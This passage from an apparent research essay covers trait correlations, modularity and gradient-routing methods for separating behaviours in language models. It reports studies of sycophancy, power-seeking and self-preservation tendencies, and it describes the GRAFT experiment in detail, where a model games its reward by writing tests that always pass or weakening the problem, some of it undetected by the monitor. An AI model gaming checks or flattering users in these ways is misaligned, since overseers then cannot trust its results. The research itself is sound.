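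There is some evidence of inheritance by these routes. *PhyloLM* (2024), which infers family trees from similarities between models' outputs, found that OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 models differed greatly from the pre-trained ones but still resembled their own parents enough to show their descent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that members of the same fine-tuning family had more similar attributes than random pairs, though the resemblance weakened with each generation between them. To test inheritance through data, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from three other models in an early version of their experiments. The changes in Llama's traits correlated with the source model's initial differences from Llama at 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but at only 0.38 for a Nemotron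 model, which was no better than chance.

The closest biological parallel is selection among clones, because a clone passes on all its genes, as a copied model passes on all its weights. In *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012) bred clones of a water flea from four lakes and selected those that were largest and smallest at maturity. When they measured the selected clones again, between 30 and 85 percent of the initial difference from the average remained. The genes had not changed, so the part that disappeared must have come from measurement error or chance differences in growth. Likewise, a model selected for its high score on a noisy test will tend to score closer to the average on a second test, and its correlated advantages will be smaller than the first test suggests.

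### The same covariance from different networks

The modules of a network do not determine $G$. Consider a network with two completely separate modules, each of which affects one trait. Every candidate's modules learn from the same data, and the quality of the data, $d$, varies from candidate to candidate:

$$t_1=\sqrt{0.6}\,d+\sqrt{0.4}\,e_1,\qquad t_2=\sqrt{0.6}\,d+\sqrt{0.4}\,e_2.$$

The terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ stand for everything particular to each module. If $d$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent, each with a variance of 1, then each trait has a variance of 1 and the covariance is 0.6, as in the example above. No weight affects both traits, so the network has no internal pleiotropy, and the only factor the traits share is in the training recipe.

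Now consider a network in which two internal factors, such as the strengths of two shared features, each affect both traits. The first raises both traits, and the second raises one and lowers the other:

$$t_1=f_1+f_2,\qquad t_2=f_1-f_2.$$

If the factors are independent and each has a variance of 0.5, both traits again have a variance of 1. But their covariance is $0.5-0.5=0$, even though both factors affect both traits. Selection of strength 0.5 on trait 1 raises each factor by 0.25. Trait 1 therefore rises by 0.5, while trait 2 stays the same on average because the factors' effects on it cancel.

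A general formula covers both examples. Let $J$ be the matrix of sensitivities of the traits to the weights or factors, and let $V$ be the covariance matrix of those weights or factors across the candidates. If the candidates differ only slightly, and successors inherit all the differences, then

$$G\approx J\,V J^{\top}.$$

In the network with separate modules, $J$ has no cross-terms, but $V$ does, because the same data shaped both modules. In the network with shared factors, $V$ has no cross-terms and every entry of $J$ is nonzero. Knowing the modules can give a developer information about $J$ at most, not about $V$. The genetics paper *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* similarly shows that two traits with tightly linked or pleiotropic genes can have any genetic correlation, depending on the effect sizes and the linkage among the genes.

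If a developer makes candidates by adding independent noise of equal size to every weight, $V$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and $G$ is proportional to $JJ^\top$. A small gradient step that increases one trait then changes the others in the same proportions as selection would. Candidates that differ in their training data or recipes have a more structured $V$, so selection and fine-tuning can have quite different side effects. For example, in the network with separate modules, selection for trait 1 also raises trait 2, while fine-tuning for trait 1 alone leaves trait 2 unchanged.

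*Is modularity necessary for evolvability?* (Hansen, 2003) begins with the usual argument for modularity, that selection can optimize each character without interference if characters can vary independently. The traits in the network with shared factors have this independence without any modules. Modularity can also weaken the response to selection. *The relationship between pleiotropy and evolvability* (Pavlicev, Cheverud and Hansen) cites Hansen's paper for the point that restricting pleiotropy reduces each trait's genetic variation. If $f_1$ affected only trait 1 and $f_2$ only trait 2, each trait would have a variance of 0.5, and the response to the same selection would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. This comparison assumes that a factor's effect on one trait doesn't get weaker when it also affects another.

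### When selection continues or the data change

The two networks behave differently when the variation among the candidates changes. The table shows the response to selection of strength 0.5 on trait 1 alone.

| Network | What varies among the candidates | Variance of each trait | Covariance | Responses of traits 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Common data and each module's own differences | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.3 |
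| Separate modules | Independent data for each module, and each module's own differences | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Separate modules | Each module's own differences only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2, 0 |
| Shared factors | $f_1$ and $f_2$ equally | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Shared factors | Mostly $f_1$ (variances 0.8 and 0.2) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Shared factors | $f_2$ only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 |

With separate modules, a developer can eliminate the correlation by choosing the data for each module independently. The correlation also disappears if selection continues until all candidates use equally good data, and the traits can then still improve one at a time.

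When two traits share factors, continued selection can create a correlation between them where there was none. Suppose developers select for more of both traits. Selection then raises $f_1$ but doesn't change $f_2$, because whatever $f_2$ adds to one trait it takes from the other. Eventually every candidate has the best available value of $f_1$, and only $f_2$ still varies, so any gain in one trait comes with an equal loss in the other. A change in the training data could also create a correlation by making one factor vary more than the other.

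Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, compared the two mechanisms in simulated populations. In one version, 120 genes each affected both traits. In others, each of 120 pairs of neighboring genes had one gene for each trait. Selection favored certain combinations of the traits for 50,000 generations. The pairs maintained a lower correlation between the traits than the pleiotropic genes did, especially at low mutation rates, even when recombination (the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction) could never separate them. A single mutation in a pleiotropic gene can move both traits in a favored direction, while a pair of genes needs two mutations. Recombination can also break up a pair but not a single gene. The counterpart of recombination for models would be combining the data for one module with different data for the other.

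Dudycha and colleagues reason similarly when they expect correlations from pleiotropy to persist regardless of recombination and selection. Each gene's effects do persist, but the example with shared factors shows that the overall correlation they produce can change a great deal. In the water fleas, selection on size at maturity produced larger correlated responses in the lakes with more sexual reproduction, whereas chance linkage should produce the opposite pattern and pleiotropy should produce no difference. Dudycha and colleagues conclude that past selection for favorable combinations was the main cause, but they studied only four lakes, so other differences between the lakes could partly explain the pattern.

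### Separate evolution without separate parts

Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, describe a biological network whose behaviors can evolve separately even though they share parts. The network consists of four "gap genes" that help divide the fruit fly embryo into segments. These genes regulate one another so densely that the network has no structural modules. In a mathematical model fitted to measurements of gene activity, the researchers removed each gene in turn at different positions along the embryo and found three regions that each need only three of the four genes. Any two of these three-gene subcircuits share two genes, and one gene, *Krüppel*, belongs to all three.

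The subcircuits differ in how sensitive they are to change. The middle one is close to a bifurcation, a point where a small change in a parameter switches a system to a different kind of behavior. This subcircuit sets the boundary between the front of the embryo, where the edges of the gene activity zones stay in place, and the rear, where they shift forward over time. In the model, strengthening *Krüppel*'s repression of the gene *hunchback* moved the boundary forward and eventually eliminated it from this region. The front subcircuit contains the same interaction, but strengthening it there did not change the subcircuit's kind of behavior, because a strong feedback loop between two of its genes kept it stable.

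This could explain a difference between species. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, the boundary lies about 40 percent of the way along the embryo, compared with 52 percent in the fruit fly. The boundary's position has evolved while the basic staggered arrangement of the gene activity zones has stayed much the same, although the same genes produce both.

In the formula for $G$, a shared component can have a large entry in $J$ for one behavior and a tiny entry for another. Two traits of a language model could be separable for the same reason, even if they use the same weights. But this separation depends on the network's current state. When Verd and colleagues strengthened two interactions in the front subcircuit, that subcircuit also crossed a bifurcation and became as changeable as the middle one. Similarly, a developer who finds no cross-effect between two traits may find one after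 further training.

The evidence comes mostly from a model of one small network, and Verd and colleagues lacked a good enough model of *Megaselia* to compare the two species directly. They also treat the subcircuits' independence as a matter of degree. The result does not show how common this kind of separation is in neural networks, but it counts against the assumption that behaviors need separate parts to evolve separately.

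### Correlations measured across models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how traits vary together across models from different developers to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability tests and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

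| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Causes less harm in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Avoids repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

More capable models scored higher on tests of moral knowledge but lower on two measures of how they actually tend to behave. Anyone who chose among these models by capability alone would therefore have tended to get a more sycophantic one.

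Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found a different pattern in newer models. They tested 24 models in 904 scenarios, many with several turns of escalating pressure, and scored 37 behaviors such as honesty, privacy protection and resistance to sycophancy. Ninety-five percent of the correlations between behaviors were positive, and the average was 0.54. A single component accounted for 60 percent of the variance. It correlated at 0.72 with a general capability index in the 19 models for which the index was available.

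Resistance to sycophancy increased with this component. The link between sycophancy and capability may therefore have reversed between the two studies, which could happen if developers of the most capable models had since started to train against sycophancy. However, the studies used different tests and models, and Petrova and Burden do not report the correlation between sycophancy and capability on its own.

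Self-preservation was the one behavior that didn't fit, with a slightly negative loading of −0.11. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. On their general scoring scale, where 5 is the best way to handle a scenario, it would mean that they are more inclined to. The loading is so close to zero that neither reading has much support.

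Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analyzed records of 27,803 runs by 80 models doing actual work rather than test scenarios. They adjusted for the task and for the software that ran the agent, then summarized the differences between models in six factors. Newer models scored higher on planning, which was associated with task success, but lower on two factors of word use that the study labels "responsible" and "energetic". This could be a correlated response, if developers kept the models that completed the most tasks and those models happened to use less social and emotional language. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agentic work may have caused the shift. The statistical method makes the factors within each family, actions or language, uncorrelated by construction, so finding six factors doesn't show that there are six independent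 traits.

A developer who chooses among versions of one model needs to know how traits covary among those versions. Hunter and colleagues come closest to measuring this. For each of three models, they created 73 to 89 versions by deliberately strengthening or weakening one trait at a time, then looked for groups of traits that varied together across the versions. Sycophancy fell into a group with power-seeking, narcissism and claims of superintelligence. On a scale from −1 to 1, sycophancy had a loading of 0.73 on the factor behind this group, and power-seeking had one of 0.81. This factor alone would give the two traits a correlation of $0.73\times0.81\approx0.59$. Selecting the least sycophantic versions from such a population should therefore also reduce power-seeking. But a developer's ordinary candidates aren't made by deliberately altering single traits, so their traits could covary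 differently.

How the versions were trained also matters. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, the side effects of fine-tuning on demonstrations correlated at only 0.42 with the side effects of reinforcement learning for the same traits. A covariance measured among versions from one kind of training may poorly predict the correlated response when a developer selects among versions from another.

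### What a correlation cannot reveal

A correlation across models doesn't show whether the traits have a common cause inside the network. In the table of hypothetical networks, separate modules with common data produce exactly the same $G$ as shared factors that vary unequally. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their correlations could reflect either a single underlying property or developers applying similar training to many behaviors at once. They still suggest that training on one property may transfer to others, but this doesn't follow from the correlations, because traits in separate modules could be just as correlated without any transfer.

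Geneticists have the same difficulty. According to *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, estimates of local genetic covariance do not distinguish variants that affect both traits from separate variants that tend to occur together. Researchers therefore use other methods to test whether the same variant affects both traits, and *Pleiotropic effects of regulatory variation in tan result in correlation* argues that final proof requires functional experiments. For models, the corresponding experiment is to change one trait in a single model and measure the other. A covariance matrix is also symmetric, so it can't represent unequal effects in the two directions. Fine-tuning often has such effects. In Hunter and colleagues' data, strengthening spitefulness changed the model's reasoning style far more than the reverse.

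The choice of measure can create a correlation. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. Across language models, one measure had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 because it also rewards accuracy. Similarly, two behavioral tests could be correlated because both require the model to follow a long conversation.

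The models in these samples are also not independent. Petrova and Burden's 24 models came from nine companies. Anthropic's three models ranked first, second and fourth, and Mistral's three were at the bottom. If each company's models inherit their traits from common weights, data or recipes, the sample contains far fewer than 24 independent observations. A correlation across companies may also differ from the correlation among one company's candidate models. Dudycha and colleagues cite a study of water fleas by Baer and Lynch in which the correlations within two populations did not match the associations between the populations' averages.

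Researchers usually see only the models that companies release, which can distort the correlation further. Suppose two traits are independent across all the models that companies train, but only those with an above-average total score are released. The release policy alone would then produce a correlation of −0.47 among the released models, because a model that scores low on one trait must score high on the other to reach the threshold.

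### Varying one module at a time

Modules can still help if developers use them to control the variation. A developer can hold the second module fixed, train ten versions of the first and keep the best. All the variation in $V$ then comes from the first module. Trait 2 is the same in every candidate, so selection can't change it.

This works only if the module that varies has no effect on the other trait. If it does, varying one part at a time can make the traits more correlated than varying all the parts together. In the network with shared factors, the traits are uncorrelated when both factors vary equally, but perfectly correlated when only $f_1$ varies. The same thing happens in the earlier three-weight network if behavior B depends on expert 1's output and the candidates differ only in expert 1's weight.

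The developer needs the alignment that Altenberg described between the directions in which traits can vary and the directions of selection. He adds that modularity may make this alignment easier to attain but is not sufficient for it. In the network with shared factors, a developer can achieve this alignment by changing $f_1$ and $f_2$ by equal amounts, which changes only trait 1. A developer who knew only that the network had two parts would not find this direction.

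Interchangeable modules would also allow a developer to improve each trait more. If a developer trains 20 complete models with two independent traits and keeps the one with the highest total, each trait improves by 1.32 standard deviations on average. If the developer could instead combine the best first module and the best second module from the same 20 models, each trait would improve by 1.87 standard deviations. The larger improvement requires each module to have the same effect on its trait in any of the models, and modules that trained together may have adapted to each other's outputs.

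## Designs that separate behaviors, and how to test them

The strongest case for modularity comes from networks trained to be separable. Their developers decide in advance which weights learn from which examples, and can train the rest of the network to work when a part is missing.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method behind several of these designs. When a developer freezes some layers, the same weights stay frozen for every training example. Gradient routing instead chooses the trainable weights example by example. The whole network still runs on each example, but a mask blocks part of the gradient, so a passage about viruses might change only the weights reserved for that subject. If a layer's output is $a$ and the mask $m$ consists of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

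$$m\odot a+(1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ equals $a$ but lets no gradient through. The sum is always $a$, so the mask affects what the network learns from the example and not its output on that example.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16, with a penalty that discouraged large values. A decoder trained on the last 16 numbers alone could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training did not separate the digits this way, since an encoding trained on only one of the two groups also allowed good reconstructions of the other.

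Routing a few examples can also capture related material. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. The words whose output directions best matched this coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption, and attribute it to the reserved part learning a feature that also helps to predict related text. Because that part is active on the related text too, they argue, it reduces the prediction error there, which weakens the training signal for other parts to learn the same feature.

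### One module for each domain

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied gradient routing to pre-training. They wanted developers to be able to offer knowledge of virology, for example, only to users with a legitimate need for it, without training a separate model for each group of users. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds to every feed-forward layer one small module per restricted domain. The layer's output is

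$$h_{\mathrm{out}}=E_1(h_{\mathrm{in}})+\sum_{i\ge 2} m_i\,E_i(h_{\mathrm{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the large core network, $E_i$ is the module for domain $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. Training and use work as follows:

1. On a batch of general text, the core runs and learns, together with the attention layers and everything else that the domains share. With probability $p_{\mathrm{cr}}$, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns.
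2. On a batch from domain $i$, the core and module $i$ both run. Module $i$ always learns, but the shared weights learn only with probability $p_{\mathrm{as}}$.
3. When the model is in use, the developer turns on the modules for the permitted domains and leaves out the others.

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that it needed to reach the same prediction error as the model under test. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its error on virology text is 2.60 at step 6,000 and 2.50 at the end. A model with an error of 2.60 then has a compute ratio of 0.6. Because error falls more slowly late in training, a ratio well below 1 can correspond to a small difference in error.

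The first test used synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with three alternatives. Data filtering trains a separate model for each set of permitted topics and leaves out stories on other topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied after ordinary training. DEMix gives each domain an expert of equal size and has no large common core. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns.

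| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The ratios for removed topics are far from zero because a model that has never seen a story about aliens can still learn English from the other stories. Data filtering is therefore the right standard for comparison, and GRAM nearly matches it with one training run instead of five. DEMix divides its feed-forward layers more completely than GRAM does, but each expert has to learn the basics of language from its own small share of the data. GRAM's modules work well partly because they depend on a common core.

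The results also depend on the training schedule. When domain text never updated the shared weights ($p_{\mathrm{as}}=0$), the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for retained ones. When it always updated them, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04. So the model learned the restricted topics better when they could also update the shared weights, but removing the modules then erased less of what it had learned.

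The other setting, $p_{\mathrm{cr}}$, controls a cross-effect between the modules and general text. When modules never ran on general stories during training, turning one on lowered the ratio for general stories from 0.98 to 0.87. With $p_{\mathrm{cr}}$ between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 whether a module was on or off. When a module ran on every general batch, the core came to depend on it, and the ratio without modules fell to 0.79. The same layout can therefore have small or large cross-effects depending on how developers train it. Roland and colleagues also note that the clusterability loss of Golechha and colleagues, which doesn't assign data to the clusters, did not increase task specialization.

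### Missing labels and larger models

Roland and colleagues also trained models on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An 800-million-parameter GRAM model again performed about as well as data filtering. When they increased one module's weight gradually from zero to one, the corresponding capability returned to its normal level and performance on general text stayed the same.

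GRAM's clearest advantage over data filtering appeared when half of the training data had no domain labels. Filtering then has to treat unlabeled virology papers as general text, so the model learns from them. GRAM instead runs and trains all its modules on unlabeled text. In a 400-million-parameter model, the ratio for removed domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption but have not tested this directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get good performance in this setting.

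GRAM stayed close to data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The ratio for removed domains fell with size under both methods. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more domain-specific features. The trend is less certain at 2 and 5 billion parameters, because they trained only one model at each of those sizes.

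### Adding modules together

Parts with entirely separate weights can still interfere with each other. For comparison with GRAM, Roland and colleagues trained a core model on general text, froze it, and trained a LoRA adapter for each of the four domains. Training one adapter could not change the core or any other adapter. With one adapter on, this model did about as well as GRAM. With all four on, it did worse in every category, including virology, where GRAM's performance stayed the same.

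Each adapter learned to work with the core alone, so when several are on, adapters in later layers receive inputs they never encountered in training. This can't be the full explanation, though, because GRAM's modules were not trained with all four on either. Roland and colleagues say they can't yet clearly explain why GRAM's modules combine better. The modules' architecture is probably not the reason, since GRAM gave similar results in their tests whether it was built from LoRA adapters or feed-forward modules.

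Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a wanted and an unwanted capability overlap substantially. They do not know how GRAM would interact with post-training, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. This matters for behavioral traits because developers often use post-training to adjust flattery and refusal. The experiments measured prediction error, which is a good measure of many skills but may not reveal a change in how a model treats its users.

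### A pool of experts for each document

EMO, the mixture of experts that Wang and colleagues designed, forms groups of experts without domain labels. It relies on the fact that the words in a document usually concern the same subject. For each document, the router averages its weights over all $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal D=\text{Top-}d\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right).$$

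Every token in the document can then use only experts from this pool, but other documents can have different pools. The pool size varies at random during training because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly with any other. Wang and colleagues also had to balance expert use across many documents at once, because balancing over only a few would have pushed tokens within the same document toward different experts.

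Keeping only the quarter of EMO's experts most relevant to each exam subject lowered scores by about 1 percentage point, and keeping only an eighth lowered them by about 3. The same cuts lowered the scores of a standard MoE with the same architecture and training data by about 10 and 15 points. Small subsets of randomly chosen experts did little better than guessing, so it matters which experts remain. The pools did little harm to the full model's performance. It scored 42.8 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with 42.4 for the standard model, and 12.0 percent on school mathematics, compared with 13.9.

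EMO's experts also specialize differently from the standard model's. Groups of tokens with similar routing had labels such as "prepositions" and "definite articles" in the standard model, and "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections" in EMO. This is much closer to premise 2 than most of the evidence from ordinary MoEs.

These results show that a domain's experts are enough for that domain. A double dissociation requires evidence that the domain needs those experts and that removing them would leave other domains intact, neither of which these results show. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts on its own and put it back into the 128-expert model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the subset alone, so the benefit of the fine-tuned experts depended on which other experts were present.

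Grouping experts by subject might even spread a trait like flattery over more of them. Flattering answers about medicine and programming would probably use different pools of experts, so a developer who wanted to reduce flattery would have to change both pools.

### Training only selected experts

A developer can also take an existing MoE and train only the experts that a task uses most. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at DeepSeek in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*. They ran a sample of the task's data through the model and ranked each layer's experts by average router weight or how often the router chose them. They trained the top experts that together accounted for 10 or 20 percent of that measure's total, and froze everything else. On six kinds of task, training 5 to 15 percent of the experts gave an average score of 50.2, nearly the same as the 51.0 from training the whole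 model. The average on seven general tests fell from 62.4 to 61.5 with one version of the method, and to 59.1 with one standard method.

Part of this advantage may come from the learning rate, which was lower for expert tuning than for either standard method. All the methods also trained on general data along with the task's data, which helps preserve other skills.

The DeepSeek researchers found almost no overlap between the top six experts for different tasks, while *The Illusion of Specialization* found nearly identical top experts across subjects at the last token of exam questions. These findings need not conflict. The DeepSeek researchers averaged over whole texts, and their tasks included translating from Cherokee and turning spoken-style commands into structured data. Very different tasks like these can use different experts even if exam questions on different subjects do not.

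*From Experts to Sub-Experts* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained only the most active groups of neurons inside the selected experts. The table gives its average results for OLMoE on six kinds of target task and on four general tests of science, broad knowledge, Chinese-language knowledge and instruction-following. The last column divides the points lost on the general tests by the points gained on the target tasks.

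| What they trained | Share of weights | Target tasks | General tests | Points lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 36.4 | 47.5 | |
| Whole model | 100% | 49.9 | 36.0 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters, rank 64 | 9.0% | 43.4 | 43.4 | 0.58 |
| Selected experts | 4.0–11.4% | 43.4 | 46.2 | 0.18 |
| Selected parts of experts | 3.2–10.4% | 46.6 | 46.0 | 0.15 |

Which weights are trained matters here. Adapters and selected experts produced the same average gain on the target tasks, but the adapters lowered scores on the general tests more than three times as much. The number of trained weights doesn't explain the difference, because smaller adapters with 4.5 percent of the weights also lowered those scores more than the selected experts did.

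A small loss on other tests can also mean that the model has learned little. In a second model, Ling-mini-2.0, expert tuning on questions about tables raised the general average slightly, but the score on the target task fell from 19.8 to 17.7. Training parts of experts raised the target score to 34.4 and left the general average almost unchanged. Tan and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be chance. All of their tests, like those in the DeepSeek study, measured skills and knowledge.

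### Separating a disposition

GRAM, EMO and expert tuning all divide models by the subject or task of the data. This works better for separating out knowledge of virology than for separating out honesty or flattery, since a model can be dishonest about any subject. To separate a disposition, a developer has to sort examples by how the model behaves in them.

Cloud and colleagues tried this with a small agent in a grid with two kinds of target square, and they wanted it to visit only one kind. The agent had one expert for each kind and a gate that weighted them. When a label was available, it determined which expert learned from the episode. Both experts received the same inputs, so they were divided by behavior. With labels on 5 percent of squares, using the desired expert worked about as well as other methods did with labels on 30 percent. An agent that was instead penalized for visiting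 the wrong kind of square learned to avoid those squares when labels were available and to seek out nearby ones when they weren't.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models. It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. The paper's method, GRAFT, adds a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter to a frozen model. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flags some answers as hacks. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, while the other answers update both. The retain adapter also trains alone on separate problems that offer no opportunity to hack. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

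In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given integers into an expression equal to a target value. It returned a solution and a test, and received full reward if the solution passed that test. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each integer appears once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

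When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged answers, the model stopped writing tests that always pass but removed the rule about integers in about 26 percent of its answers. With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38 percent of its answers, but deleting the forget adapter reduced all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle that allowed no cheating, the remaining model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Training only on the separate problems produced a much smaller improvement, so the model must have learned much of the skill in the setting where it could also cheat.

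The most informative control used both adapters without routing, so every answer updated both. Ward and colleagues still deleted the forget adapter at the end. This model learned the puzzle as well as the routed model did, but it cheated in about 22 percent of its answers. Since both models had the same parts and the same adapter was deleted from each, how training examples were assigned to the adapters must account for much of the difference.

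GRAFT is strong evidence that developers can separate a disposition from a skill while a model is learning both, but weaker evidence about dispositions the model already has. The adapters hold only what the model learns during this training, so any earlier tendency to cheat stays in the frozen weights. Persona vectors for sycophancy appear early in pre-training, so an adapter added later may fail to isolate much of a model's flattery. Insincere compliments are also harder for a program to detect than tests that always pass.

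No published work seems to report comparable results for honesty or flattery in a language model of ordinary size, so for now the evidence that dispositions can be separated comes mainly from work on reward hacking.

### The cross-effect table

A direct test of behavioral independence intervenes on each module in turn and measures every trait each time. If $T_j$ is the score for trait $j$, each cell of the resulting table is

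$$C_{kj}=T_j(\text{after the intervention on module }k)-T_j(\text{before}).$$

Suppose a model agrees with 40 percent of users' mistaken opinions and solves 70 percent of a set of programming problems. Module 1 is supposed to produce flattery and module 2 code. The developer removes each module in turn and gets these changes, in percentage points:

| Intervention | Flattery | Code |
|---|---|---|
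| Remove module 1 | −30 | −6 |
| Remove module 2 | −3 | −40 |

The effects on the diagonal are intended, and the others are cross-effects. Saha and colleagues used an index equal to the smaller intended effect minus the larger cross-effect. Here it is $30-6=24$ points, or 0.24, so the modules are partly specialized. Whether the traits count as independent depends on how large a cross-effect the developer will tolerate, which should be decided before the test. If the tolerance is 5 points for flattery and 2 for code, removing module 2 passes and removing module 1 fails.

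The table can also suggest a better intervention. Suppose that the effects add up and are proportional to how much the developer weakens or strengthens a module. To reduce flattery by 20 points without changing code, the developer needs amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$ for which

$$-30x_1-3x_2=-20,\qquad -6x_1-40x_2=0.$$

The solution is $x_1\approx0.68$ and $x_2\approx-0.10$, so the developer would weaken module 1 by 68 percent and strengthen module 2 by 10 percent. Cross-effects therefore don't always prevent independent control. But if the two rows of the table were proportional, no combination of these interventions could change flattery alone.

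The table should also include traits the developer has no reason to think will change, with test questions on several subjects for each.

### Controls

Removing a module can make the whole model worse, which can be mistaken for a specific effect. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words to a small set of neurons in a 0.7-billion-parameter model and then deleted those neurons. Prediction error rose by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The selective effect appeared only after they briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair it and then retrained it on two virology examples. The remaining increases were 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for ordinary text.

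A control for general damage disturbs randomly chosen weights until the error on ordinary text rises as much as it did when the developer removed the module. In the example above, suppose that this reduces flattery by 4 points and code by 5. Then 26 points of module 1's effect on flattery are specific to the module, but only 1 point of its effect on code is. The model would still be worse at coding without the module, but the developer would know that repairing the model is more likely to help than redrawing the boundary between the modules.

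Retraining tests whether removal has eliminated a trait or only suppressed it. In the story experiment, a small amount of retraining raised MaxEnt's ratio for removed topics from 0.84 to 0.98, so the model had kept most of what it seemed to have forgotten. GRAM's ratio rose from 0.77 to 0.86. Data filtering gave almost the same figures, even though a filtered model never learned the removed topics, so a rise of this size doesn't show that GRAM had only suppressed them. Retraining tests should therefore include a comparison model that never learned the trait and receives the same retraining.

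The developer should also fill in a second table by fine-tuning each module instead of removing it. Later layers may compensate for a missing module, which would hide its effects on other behaviors, and they may respond differently when the module is present but changed. The second table should also have a row for training the shared core, since every module depends on it.

Testing modules one at a time misses interactions between them. If $T$ is the score for code, the interaction between two removals is

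$$I=T(\text{both removed})-T(\text{1 removed})-T(\text{2 removed})+T(\text{neither removed}).$$

In the example, the model solves 70 percent of the programming problems with both modules, 64 percent without module 1, and 30 percent without module 2. If it solves 10 percent without both, then $I=10-64-30+70=-14$. Removing both modules lowers the score by 14 points more than the sum of the two separate losses, perhaps because each module can partly replace the other. The calculation that combined a weaker module 1 with a stronger module 2 would then be unreliable. A developer can test all 16 on-and-off combinations of four modules. Twenty modules have more than a million combinations but only 190 pairs, so a developer could test the pairs instead.

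Finally, the developer needs several training runs with different random seeds, because training determines what each module learns. Repeating the test on one network measures only the test's precision. Suppose that removing module 1 changes the code score by −2, −9, −1, −8 and −10 points in five runs. The average is −6, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −11 to −1. To claim that the cross-effect is within the 2-point tolerance, the developer would need the whole interval to lie between −2 and 2. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough. Ward and colleagues used eight seeds for GRAFT, and Roland and colleagues used three for most of their models.
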